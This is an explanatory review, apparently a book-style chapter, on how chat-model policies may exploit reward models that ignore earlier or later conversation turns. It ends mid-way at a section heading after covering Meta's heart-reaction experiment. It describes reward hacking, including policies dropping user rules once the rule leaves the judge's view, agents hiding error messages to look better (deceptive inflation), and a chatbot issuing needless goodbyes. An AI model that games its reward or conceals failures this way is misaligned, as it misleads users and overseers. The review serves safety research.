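# How policies exploit reward models that miss parts of long conversations

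## Rewards that miss part of a conversation

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation. It takes the messages so far as input and writes the next one. Developers first train it to continue ordinary text, then usually to imitate example dialogues. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a second program gives each reply a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more probable. The model learns whatever raises the reward, so it can learn faulty behavior if the reward is faulty.

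When a reward model scores the twentieth reply in a conversation, it may receive only the last few messages, or receive all of them but make little use of the early ones. It can then miss that the reply breaks a rule the user set in the first message. Many people who work on chat models suspect that this teaches models to drop early instructions, contradict themselves, or ask again for information the user has already given. The suspicion is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. Many of the same failures could also occur because the training data consisted of single exchanges, or because the model handled long conversations badly before reinforcement learning began.

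### How a reward trains a chat model

In reinforcement learning terms, the chat model is the policy, which gives each possible next reply a probability based on the conversation so far. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training conversational agents, defines the situation the policy faces at each point as the full history up to and including the latest user message. We write $h$ for this history and $y$ for a reply. A turn is one user message and the reply to it.

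The reward usually comes from a reward model, a model that developers train on preference pairs. Each pair holds two replies to the same history, with a human or AI judgement of which is better. The reward model gives each reply a number $r(h,y)$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two such numbers into the probability that a judge prefers the first reply:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid h) = \frac{e^{r(h,y_1)}}{e^{r(h,y_1)} + e^{r(h,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(h,y_1) - r(h,y_2)\big)$$

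Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$ over the pairs. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to both, even an amount that depends on the history, would not change the fit. The zero point of such a score therefore has no meaning. Some developers skip the reward model and prompt a general language model, called an LLM judge, to give the score.

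Next comes the update to the policy. In a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the policy writes several replies to one history, the reward scores each, and the algorithm compares each score with the average of the group. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses the method in this way, with histories that it draws from a dataset. The difference from the group average is, up to scaling, the reply's advantage $A$, and the basic policy-gradient step moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

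$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(h,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid h)\big]$$

which makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity they maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(h,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

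The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution over replies has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The penalty is the same whether the movement improves the replies or raises the score without improving them.

Reward hacking means raising the reward through behaviour that does not improve, or that harms, what the reward was meant to measure. The behaviour can be as banal as the policy frequently starting its replies with "Okay", as happened in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026).

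A missed message does not automatically lead to hacking. Suppose a user's first message asks for British spelling and the reward takes no account of it. American spelling then costs nothing and earns nothing, so training has no reason to change how often it occurs, and the KL penalty helps to hold the failure near its starting rate. Call this indifference. Now suppose the user asked for replies under fifty words, and the reward happens to favour detail. Every breach of the limit raises the score, and training pushes breaches above their starting rate. That is exploitation, and the claim that policies exploit the gaps in a reward needs evidence of this second kind. (The formal treatment, in terms of partial observation, has a section of its own.)

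### Three ways of under-reading

A reward's field of view is the part of the conversation that it receives as input and can be shown to use. Under-reading means scoring a reply without accounting for relevant earlier turns.

The most obvious reason a reward model misses part of a conversation is that designers trim its input to save money, since LLM judges cost money for each token (a word or a piece of one). *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes a platform for routers, programs that decide which of several language models should answer each message. An LLM judge scores every candidate reply from 1 to 10, and the designers cut each earlier message to 1,000 characters to save tokens, reasoning that this preserves the topical and stylistic cues. It may, but 1,000 characters is fewer than two hundred words of English, so the judge never sees a condition in the discarded part of a long opening message.

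Some judges are deliberately given only part of a conversation. *Raincheck* (2026), a paper on running multimodal chat models more efficiently, gives its judge the candidate's own earlier replies for one benchmark. For another, it provides only the current answer and a five-question checklist, because that benchmark measures single answers. Neither paper trains a chat policy on these scores. They show that such judges exist and that their designers have sensible reasons for limiting the context, but not what a policy would learn from their scores.

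A reward model may not use the whole conversation history even when it receives it. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a test called Long-RewardBench, in which a model receives a question, a long context and two candidate answers, and picks the better answer. Guessing scores 50%. These are the accuracies of five of the models, by context length in tokens:

| Model acting as the reward | 4K | 32K | 128K |
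|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 74.9% | 32.8% | 36.5% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% | 16.8% | 0.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5% | 52.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.4% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 56.5% | 80.9% |

Tang and colleagues report that in preliminary tests, strong reward models fell below 50% accuracy once the context passed 4,000 tokens, "degenerating into near-random judgments". Their table does not fully support that description. It includes a score of 0.8%, whereas guessing between two answers would give 50%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the model often returned no usable verdict, and Tang and colleagues attribute much of the sub-chance performance to badly formatted output. Two of the five models did better at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000. The collapse was also found in generative reward models, which write out a judgement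 in words. Two scalar reward models, which return only a number, were already highly accurate and gained only about two points from extra training. The test also has no chat category.

Even so, one of their experiments tested how the problem affects a trained model. They had a language model write two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, kept whichever answer the reward model scored higher, and trained the language model on the winners. Using their long-context reward model improved results on a separate benchmark, while the scores from a conventional short-context one gave no effective supervision. A reward model that judges long text poorly can therefore make training ineffective, but the experiment did not test whether a language model would learn to exploit that weakness.

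*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, comes closer to dialogue. It tested whether thirteen language models could pick the better of two running summaries of a long conversation, one sound and one that had skipped more than one turn. This was the hardest of the three tasks for all thirteen. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 68.25% of the time, and the best open model reached 58.38%. Half of the dialogue settings used pairs in which both summaries still led to the right final answer, and in one of those Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 45.91%. Such pairs matter because a judge that relies on the final answer will overlook a gap in the middle whenever that answer is right. The figures need some caution because the models were judging summaries, not replies to a user, and because Tang and colleagues counted every output they could not parse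 as wrong.

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, uses 318 simulated customer-service dialogues, averaging 16.6 turns, in which the agent breaks a written guideline at known points. Gemini-3-pro, the strongest judge, flagged between 91% and 95% of the violations, depending on the business domain, but labelled every turn correctly in only about half of the conversations. Nine dedicated reward models did much worse, and none got more than 38% of conversations entirely right in any domain.

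That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Yang and colleagues took a scalar reward model's verdict from the sign of its score, but a score fitted by the Bradley–Terry formula has no meaningful zero. One model flagged 96% of the healthcare violations but cleared only 14% of the compliant turns, a pattern that a misplaced zero would produce. The generative reward models received each agent turn on its own, so their failures cannot show that they process conversation history poorly. The team also selected violations that an LLM judge had already missed, which makes the whole test harder than ordinary traffic.

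*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) planted one flaw in one turn of a conversation and asked 21 judges to pick the better of two conversations, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. It used the Bradley–Terry formula to rate judges and conversation pairs on a single scale, and the judges' ratings spanned nearly 1,200 points. On a pair rated 1,200, the formula gives the top judge, gemini-3.1-pro, about a 99% chance of getting all three parts right, and the bottom one, gpt-oss-20b, about 7%. Weak judges often noticed a flaw but misnamed it, which would matter less if the reward depended only on the choice of the better conversation. Even so, the judges differ so much that readers learn little from being told an LLM judge read the whole conversation unless they also know which judge it was.

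Judges can miss late turns as well as early ones. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests judges on records of software agents at work. The judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end when it followed a run of successful, harmless turns.

An experimenter can test whether an LLM judge tracked the earlier turns by changing or deleting one of them, leaving the reply alone, and seeing whether the score changes. *SKG-Eval* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that such tracking is "unfalsifiable" because the judge's record of those turns exists only inside the model's attention.

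The remaining cause of under-reading is the preference labels. If the better reply in nearly every preference pair is better regardless of the conversation history, because it is clearer, more accurate or more polite, a reward model that ignored the history, with $r(h,y) = g(y)$, could predict nearly every label. The training loss would then do little to make it use the history in its input.

The evidence for this route is mostly conjecture. Yang and colleagues say their nine reward models probably failed because they had learned from single-turn preferences, but they did not test this explanation. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,400 examples from their own multi-turn pipeline, its share of fully correct conversations rose from under 2% to between 39% and 51%, so suitable labels evidently help a great deal. But someone would have to train the same model on an equal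 number of single-turn examples and compare the results to show that single-turn labels caused the original failure.

### The past and the future

Besides under-reading what came before a reply, a reward can leave out what comes after it. A next-turn reward scores one reply without counting its effect on later turns, even if the score is based on the whole conversation so far.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* writes the reward at turn $t$ as $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, x_{t+1})$, a function of the full history $s_t$, the reply $a_t$ and the user's next message $x_{t+1}$. Reinforcement learning over a whole conversation maximises the sum $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) discounts later turns. Under-reading replaces $s_t$ with part of it. A next-turn reward keeps all of $s_t$ but drops every term after the first, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma$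 to zero.

Suppose a user asks for a holiday plan and gives no budget. A confident plan may score higher than a question about money when the reply is scored alone, but much lower once the next few turns count. Rereading earlier turns would not correct this. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains models to ask useful questions, addresses the problem by adding a capped immediate reward for the information a question draws out to a lookahead value that credits the question with its later consequences. In the opposite case, a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message and gets a recipe with almonds in the tenth. The relevant information is entirely in the past, so a next-turn reward would catch the mistake as long as the first message was in its input and affected the score.

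Papers often conflate rewards that miss earlier messages with rewards that miss later ones, partly because "single-turn" is used for both. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* repeats the common observation that policies trained on next-turn rewards "optimize the immediate turn at the expense of the conversation as a whole". That description would also fit a policy whose reward missed the opening messages. But in the paper's single-turn set-up, the reward model scores each reply together with the history before it, so it misses only what comes after the reply.

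The remedies also differ. If the reward stops at the next reply, a wider context window won't help. A user simulator, a language model that plays the user, lets training run through whole conversations, but it doesn't fix a judge that overlooks the first message. A conversation-level reward, which is one score or preference for a whole conversation, covers both past and future in principle. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) uses this kind of reward in training, basing it on the conversation's outcome and giving it at the end of the episode. However, such a reward gives little information about which turn deserved the credit, and it is still unreliable if the judge reads long transcripts badly.

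### Four behaviours and four tests

The suspected effects are four behaviours. First, a policy may drop an early constraint, as when the user asks at the outset for vegetarian recipes only and the ninth reply calls for chicken stock. Second, it may contradict an earlier correct claim, for example by saying in its second reply that a museum closes on Mondays and recommending a Monday visit in its sixth. *RankJudge*, by Tang and colleagues, lists these two behaviours as "instruction forgetting" and "self-contradiction". Third, the policy may repeat itself or ask again for information it already has, such as an order number the user gave three messages earlier. Fourth, it may behave well only in the turns that the reward covers, bluffing through five replies and then carefully checking its facts in the final one, the only reply that is scored.

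Each of these also appears in models for reasons unrelated to which parts of a conversation the reward covers. The later sections use four tests to help tell the cases apart.

Studies that report only the finished model cannot show whether the behaviour was rarer before reinforcement learning. If the model forgot instructions just as often then, the reward at most failed to correct the forgetting, which is fully explained by a reward that neither encouraged nor discouraged it or by a limit the model already had.

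If a policy is exploiting what its reward model misses, the behaviour should become more common with training while scores fall on a measure that reads the whole conversation. A rising reward alone isn't evidence of exploitation, because the reward should also rise when training works. The evidence is a widening gap between the reward and the fuller measure. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) gives an example of such a measure. The first turn sets a constraint, several distracting turns follow, and a later turn tests whether the constraint still holds. An LLM judge then assesses the reply, given the full history and the constraint. Across the models tested, average retention stayed between 90.0% and 91.9% from the third turn to the twelfth, though one model was clearly unstable while the others were steady. The paper also found that a model can restate a rule correctly and break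 it one turn later, so asking a model what it remembers doesn't replace checking what it does. The judge can also misread a conversation, so its verdicts need checking against human readers or planted errors.

The most direct test is to change only how much of the conversation the judge reads and see whether the policy's behaviour changes. Researchers can train two policies from the same starting model, with the same data and judge, but let the judge read four turns in one run and the whole conversation in the other. If the failures differ, the amount the judge read caused the difference. Experiments that also introduce a stronger judge or a new scoring rubric cannot separate the effects.

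Moving from training on single replies to training on whole conversations usually changes both the reward and the histories, because the policy must now continue conversations that it wrote itself. A model that has only continued other people's dialogues may do worse on its own (covariate shift, which a later section covers), and practice would fix this even if the reward stayed the same. An experiment can separate the two effects by training both policies on the same recorded histories and varying only the reward. If the difference in their behaviour then disappears, the histories are the more likely cause.

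## What a policy learns when the reward sees only part of the conversation

In an invented six-turn conversation, the user writes "no dairy" in the first message and asks for another recipe in each later message. The reward scores each reply from the current and previous turns, so its input includes the rule only at turns 1 and 2. A dairy-free recipe scores 0.70. A recipe with dairy scores 0.80, because the judgements behind the reward slightly favour richer food, but the reward subtracts 1.0 if the rule is in its input. The user remembers the rule throughout, so every breach lowers the true value by 1.0.

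| Behaviour over six turns | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Comply at turns 1 and 2, violate at turns 3 to 6 | 4.60 | 0.60 |
| Always violate | 2.80 | −1.20 |

The highest-reward strategy of the three is to comply while the rule is in view and drop it afterwards. It earns 0.40 more reward than perfect compliance but leaves the user 3.60 worse off. A developer who checked only the first two turns would find nothing wrong. Ignoring the rule from the start scores poorly, because the two visible breaches reduce the reward by 2.0.

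In this example, we should expect violations to jump at turn 3. If the reward model were given four turns instead of two, the jump should move to turn 5. A model that simply loses track of long conversations would not be expected to fail exactly when the rule leaves the reward model's input.

### How far training moves the policy

The table compares fixed behaviours, but training starts from a model with habits of its own, and the KL penalty makes it costly to depart from them. For a single history $h$, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty has a simple form:

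$$\pi^*(y \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z(h)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid h)\,e^{r(h,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(h)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To derive the formula, add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y \mid h)$ to zero:

$$r(h,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid h)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

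Solving for $\pi$ gives the optimal policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation and describes the optimum as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

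Suppose the starting model puts dairy in 10% of its recipes for this user, and $\beta = 0.05$. Treat each turn separately and sort the possible replies into two kinds, with dairy and without. $Z(h)$ cancels in the ratio, so at an unseen turn the odds of a dairy recipe become

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times e^{(0.80-0.70)/0.05} = \frac{1}{9} \times e^{2} \approx 0.82$$

which is a probability of about 45%. At turns 1 and 2 the dairy recipe trails by 0.90, the same calculation multiplies its odds by $e^{-18}$, and it all but disappears. Over the six turns, expected reward rises from 4.06 to 4.38 while expected true value falls from 3.66 to 2.58. This is exploitation, and it produces the widening gap between the reward and a fuller measure that the previous section gave as one of its tests.

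Now suppose both recipes score 0.70 when the rule is out of view. The exponential factor is $e^0 = 1$, so the violation rate at those turns stays at 10%. The conversation's true value still rises slightly, from 3.60 to 3.80, because training removes the violations at turns 1 and 2. If the dairy-free recipe instead scored 0.10 higher with the rule out of view, violations at those turns would fall to about 1.5%. Whether violations there rise or fall therefore depends on which reply scores higher when the rule is absent, which a researcher can measure by deleting the opening message and scoring both replies.

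The size of the effect depends heavily on $\beta$. With the original scores, the violation rate at unseen turns is 23% when $\beta = 0.1$ and 94% when $\beta = 0.02$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring replies that the starting model can produce. The effect also depends on the starting rate. With $\beta = 0.05$, the same incentive that raises the violation rate from 10% to 45% would raise a starting rate of 1% to only 7%. A small rise in a rare failure can therefore indicate a strong incentive.

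These figures describe an ideal optimum, in which the policy can behave independently after every history. A real network uses the same parameters at every turn. What it learns about the rule at turns 1 and 2 may carry over to turn 3 and keep violations well below 45%, or its growing tendency to use cream at turn 3 may spread back to turns 1 and 2.

The calculation also assumes that a reply has no effect on later scores. Where it does, the immediate reward in the formula gives way to $Q^*(h,y)$, the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, as in the version that *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the matching rule for the value of a situation before the policy has replied:

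$$V^*(h) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[e^{Q^*(h,y)/\beta}\right]$$

In the recipe conversation, this matters if the reply at turn 2 can end with "dairy-free, as you asked". Those words put the rule back into the judge's input at turn 3, where a violation would then lower the score by 1.0. If the note doesn't change the turn-2 score and the turn-3 reply doesn't repeat it, optimising over the whole conversation multiplies the odds of omitting the note by $(0.9 + 0.1e^{2})/(0.9 + 0.1e^{-18})$, or about 1.8. Optimising each turn separately doesn't change those odds. Training on whole conversations can thus make the problem worse if the judge still reads only two turns, because the policy gains from keeping the rule out of the judge's input.

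### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

The closest published theory is about human evaluators who see only part of what the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers learn the reward from people's comparisons.

In their model an agent passes through a sequence of states $s$ with total true value $G(s)$. The evaluator receives only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and holds a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, a probability for each sequence $s'$ that might lie behind it. The evaluator then judges the sequence by its average value under that belief:

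$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the score, but the learning algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Given unlimited comparisons, the algorithm can recover the differences in $G_{\text{obs}}$ from the choice probabilities, but it treats them as differences in $G$.

$J(\pi)$ is the average of $G$ over the sequences that a policy produces, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. By Proposition 4.1, if each state always produces the same observation, a policy is optimal according to RLHF if it maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good its work looks to the evaluator.

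Lang and colleagues then split the evaluator's mistakes into overestimation error, $E^+(s) = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s))$, and underestimation error, $E^-(s) = \max(0, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$. A bar marks the average over a policy's behaviour. Relative to a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if both $\overline{E}^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are higher. It shows *overjustification* if both $\overline{E}^-$ and $J$ are lower, meaning that the evaluator underrates it less but the results are worse.

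In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then choose to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The total reward is 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, 11 if it also installs CUDA successfully, and −4 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can also suppress the error message. A hidden failure is worth $-4-r$, where $r$ is how much the evaluator dislikes concealment, and it leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

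Suppose $r = 5$ and an evaluator who sees that log assigns a 20% probability to a hidden failure. The log then looks worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-9) = -1$, while an openly reported failure looks worth −4. If CUDA installs successfully more than a third of the time, so that trying is worthwhile, RLHF selects the policy that tries and suppresses errors. The evaluator overrates each hidden failure by 8 points, since its true value is −9. In general, hiding a failure looks better than reporting it whenever the evaluator's probability of a hidden failure is below $5/(5+r)$, which is one half here.

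Making the evaluator more suspicious is not a simple fix. Suppose CUDA installation fails so often that the agent should stop after installing the drivers. An evaluator whose suspicion is above the threshold marks the agent down for the short log, even though the agent hid nothing. RLHF then selects a policy that attempts the CUDA installation with full logging, despite the high chance of failure. The evaluator no longer underrates the agent but gets a worse result, which is called overjustification.

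Lang and colleagues' second example shows overjustification more plainly. An agent installs NumPy, and the default log is empty if the installation succeeds. A doubtful evaluator can't distinguish success from no attempt, so RLHF favours a long, detailed log that the evaluator would prefer not to read. With a sufficiently trusting evaluator, RLHF selects a policy that skips the installation. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work when fifteen minutes would do, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

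Theorem 4.5 shows that these two failures cover every case of a certain kind. It assumes deterministic observations. It takes a policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$, and a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$. Relative to $\pi^*$, the policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that $E^+(s) - E^-(s) = G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)$ for every sequence. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives

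$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Going from $\pi^*$ to $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side must grow equally, which requires average overestimation to rise or average underestimation to fall. Each of these changes matches one of the definitions.

The theorem therefore classifies failures without showing how often partial observation leads to a worse policy, or how much worse. It also assumes exact optima, unlimited data and a noisily rational evaluator. Lang and colleagues admit that the last assumption is false of people but consider it optimistic. A lemma in their proof requires only two policies, one with higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lower $J$ than the other, so it can also compare a partly trained policy with its starting model. The recipe policy meets this condition if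 the reward stands in for $G_{\text{obs}}$. Training at $\beta = 0.05$ raises its average overestimation from 0.40 to 1.80, while underestimation stays at zero.

### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that developers model what the evaluator believes and interpret the feedback accordingly. They explain the idea with an early experiment on a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of a ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knows this can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good, and reward real grasps.

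Lang and colleagues ran a small test with simulated evaluators in four settings where ordinary RLHF had chosen a suboptimal policy. When they gave the learning algorithm the correct belief model, it found the optimal policy in three of the four. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting was consistent with several answers.

Lang and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.2 that even unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator may not determine the true values. The feedback fixes them only up to a constant and up to any difference that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs. For instance, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of those two outcomes. An algorithm could assign a huge value to success with errors suppressed,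 fit all the feedback perfectly, and then train an agent to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues also prove that where no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

A more practical obstacle is that nobody can write down the probability a person gives to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré replace those probabilities with beliefs about features, such as whether an installation succeeded. They show that a developer doesn't need the evaluator's exact belief model. A broader model is enough if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the exact model allows, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity under the broader model. They suggest building it from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, but report no experiments. Their version covers an evaluator who receives everything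 and still misjudges it, such as someone who reads a whole proof and misses the error. A reward model that receives the full conversation but uses little of it is a similar case.

Lang and colleagues prove that partial observation does no harm, meaning $J_{\text{obs}} = J$, in the special case where the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly from it. In a related result, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that a human who knows the policy of an assistant with the same goals can keep well-calibrated beliefs even when the assistant withholds information. A reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes is far from meeting this condition. In the recipe example, the violation rate at unseen turns rises from 10% to 45%, and the scores do not reflect this increase.

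Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with exactly the human's goals must sometimes withhold information, for instance to communicate something more important. An omission by a chat model is therefore weak evidence of a bad reward unless someone shows that it made the conversation worse.

Evaluators' preferences also depend on what they believe an agent will do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car will drive well enough to stay on it. In a human study, they found that changing evaluators' beliefs about an agent's ability significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. The study didn't concern dialogue, but the same problem should arise when someone compares a clarifying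 question with an immediate answer, because the question is worth little if the model will make poor use of the user's reply.

### From a human evaluator to a reward model

Part of the theory applies directly to chat models. Cutting a given transcript to its last two turns always gives the same result, so truncation meets the theorem's assumption about observations. Deceptive inflation then corresponds to hiding a lapse, as when a policy breaks a rule that is no longer in the reward model's input or omits a reminder that would put the rule back there. Overjustification corresponds to restating work so that it appears in that input. Suppose a user builds a shopping list over six turns and wants only the new items each time. A reward model that receives only the last two turns and favours complete lists will reward the policy for reprinting the whole list, which the user then has to reread.

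These translations are inferences, because the theorem concerns a person's beliefs and a reward model may have none. The arithmetic holds for any score, but the labels depend on where the score's zero is. A Bradley–Terry score has no meaningful zero, so one can subtract 4.00 from the reward of every six-turn conversation. Always complying then earns 0.20 against a true value of 4.20, an underestimate of 4.00. Violating the rule from turn 3 earns 0.60 against a true value of 0.60, with no error. Under the formal definitions, the same dairy recipes now count as overjustification instead of deceptive inflation. In Lang and colleagues' model the evaluator's beliefs fix the zero, but with a reward model a researcher has to look at what the replies do to decide which label fits.

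A reward model could still score replies as though it had estimated what the missing turns said. Suppose developers train it on judgements from people who read whole conversations, but give it only the last two turns of each. It may learn roughly the average judgement over all the histories that fit those turns. If a share $q$ of the users in those histories had banned dairy, a dairy recipe would score about $0.80 - q$, and the dairy-free one would win once $q$ passed 10%. At $q = 20\%$, training would reduce violations of bans that are missing from the reward model's input, but the other 80% of users would lose a dairy recipe they would have liked. Training would also reward the policy for repeatedly adding "you said dairy is fine", because the reminder puts the missing permission back into the reward model's input.

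The word "deceptive" also needs care here, because in Lang and colleagues' model the person who is misled is the person whose values count, while in the recipe conversation the user can see the cheese and only the score is wrong. However, their analysis excludes agents that tell the evaluator how their own work went. Chat models do this constantly, and a reply such as "this follows everything you asked for" could raise the score from a reward model that sees only part of the conversation, whether or not the claim is true.

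*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar empirical result, though it doesn't test the theorem. After RLHF, a model made explicitly positive claims in 84.5% of cases where the truth was unknown, up from 20.9%, and in 67.9% of cases where it was negative, up from 11.8%. The paper concludes that RLHF amplifies deception more when the truth is unknown. However, the difference is modest, since the odds rose about 21-fold and 16-fold, and a reward that simply favoured positive claims could produce most of both increases. The comparison varied the truth of the claim, not how much evidence the evaluator saw. The story-question experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), covered in a later section, is more directly relevant to evaluators with partial information.

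## Repeated goodbyes in Meta's chatbot

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, to earn heart reactions from users. The version trained with the most weight on heart reactions began saying goodbye to people who were not leaving. This case is much better evidence than a transcript alone because the team changed the weight on a single reward, tested the resulting models on the public and published how often the word "bye" appeared.

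### From heart reactions to a reward

Meta AI users can hold a finger on a message to add a heart emoji, and about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with users coming back. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return.

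The reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a message will get a heart. It is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and a classification layer in place of its usual output. The team trained it on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. They oversampled replies with hearts so that these made up 10% of the examples. On 5,000 later conversations it reached an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it would rank a random message with a heart above a random message without one 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often live users gave hearts.

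The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Three versions all had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but their weights on P[Love] were 0, 0.1 and 0.3. For each prompt, the policy generated four replies and was trained towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so P[Love] determined the winning replies on prompts from real traffic, apparently without a helpfulness score for them. A needless goodbye could therefore win there even if the helpfulness reward would have lowered its score.

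| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence intervals for these gains are 0.7% to 18.7% and 18.7% to 37.4%, respectively. The team calculated them as if every prompt were independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider. The moderate version's gain could therefore be close to zero, while the aggressive version's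 is much harder to attribute to chance.

Both versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues counted questions at the end of a reply, such as "How can I help you further?", and many users would not miss those. The loss matters more in one of their examples, where the baseline asks an unhappy user what is on their mind and the reply with the higher P[Love] score instead offers a list of support resources.

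The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Percentage changes in a Bradley–Terry score mean little, but the gap between two scores gives an expected win rate. A reply that leads by 0.25, the gap between the baseline and the aggressive version, should win about 56% of comparisons, and one that leads by 0.07 should win about 52%.

The clearest example is a transcript in which a user types gibberish four times and then "ok", and the aggressive version says goodbye in all five replies. Its third reply begins "You're welcome!" although the user hasn't thanked it. Han and colleagues found that repeated goodbyes were most common when the user's message was unclear. They saw the repetition only in the aggressive version and classed the moderate one as free of visible reward hacking. But the moderate version already used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and well over half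 of the total increase had occurred at a weight of 0.1, where no repetition had been seen.

### Why a goodbye scored well

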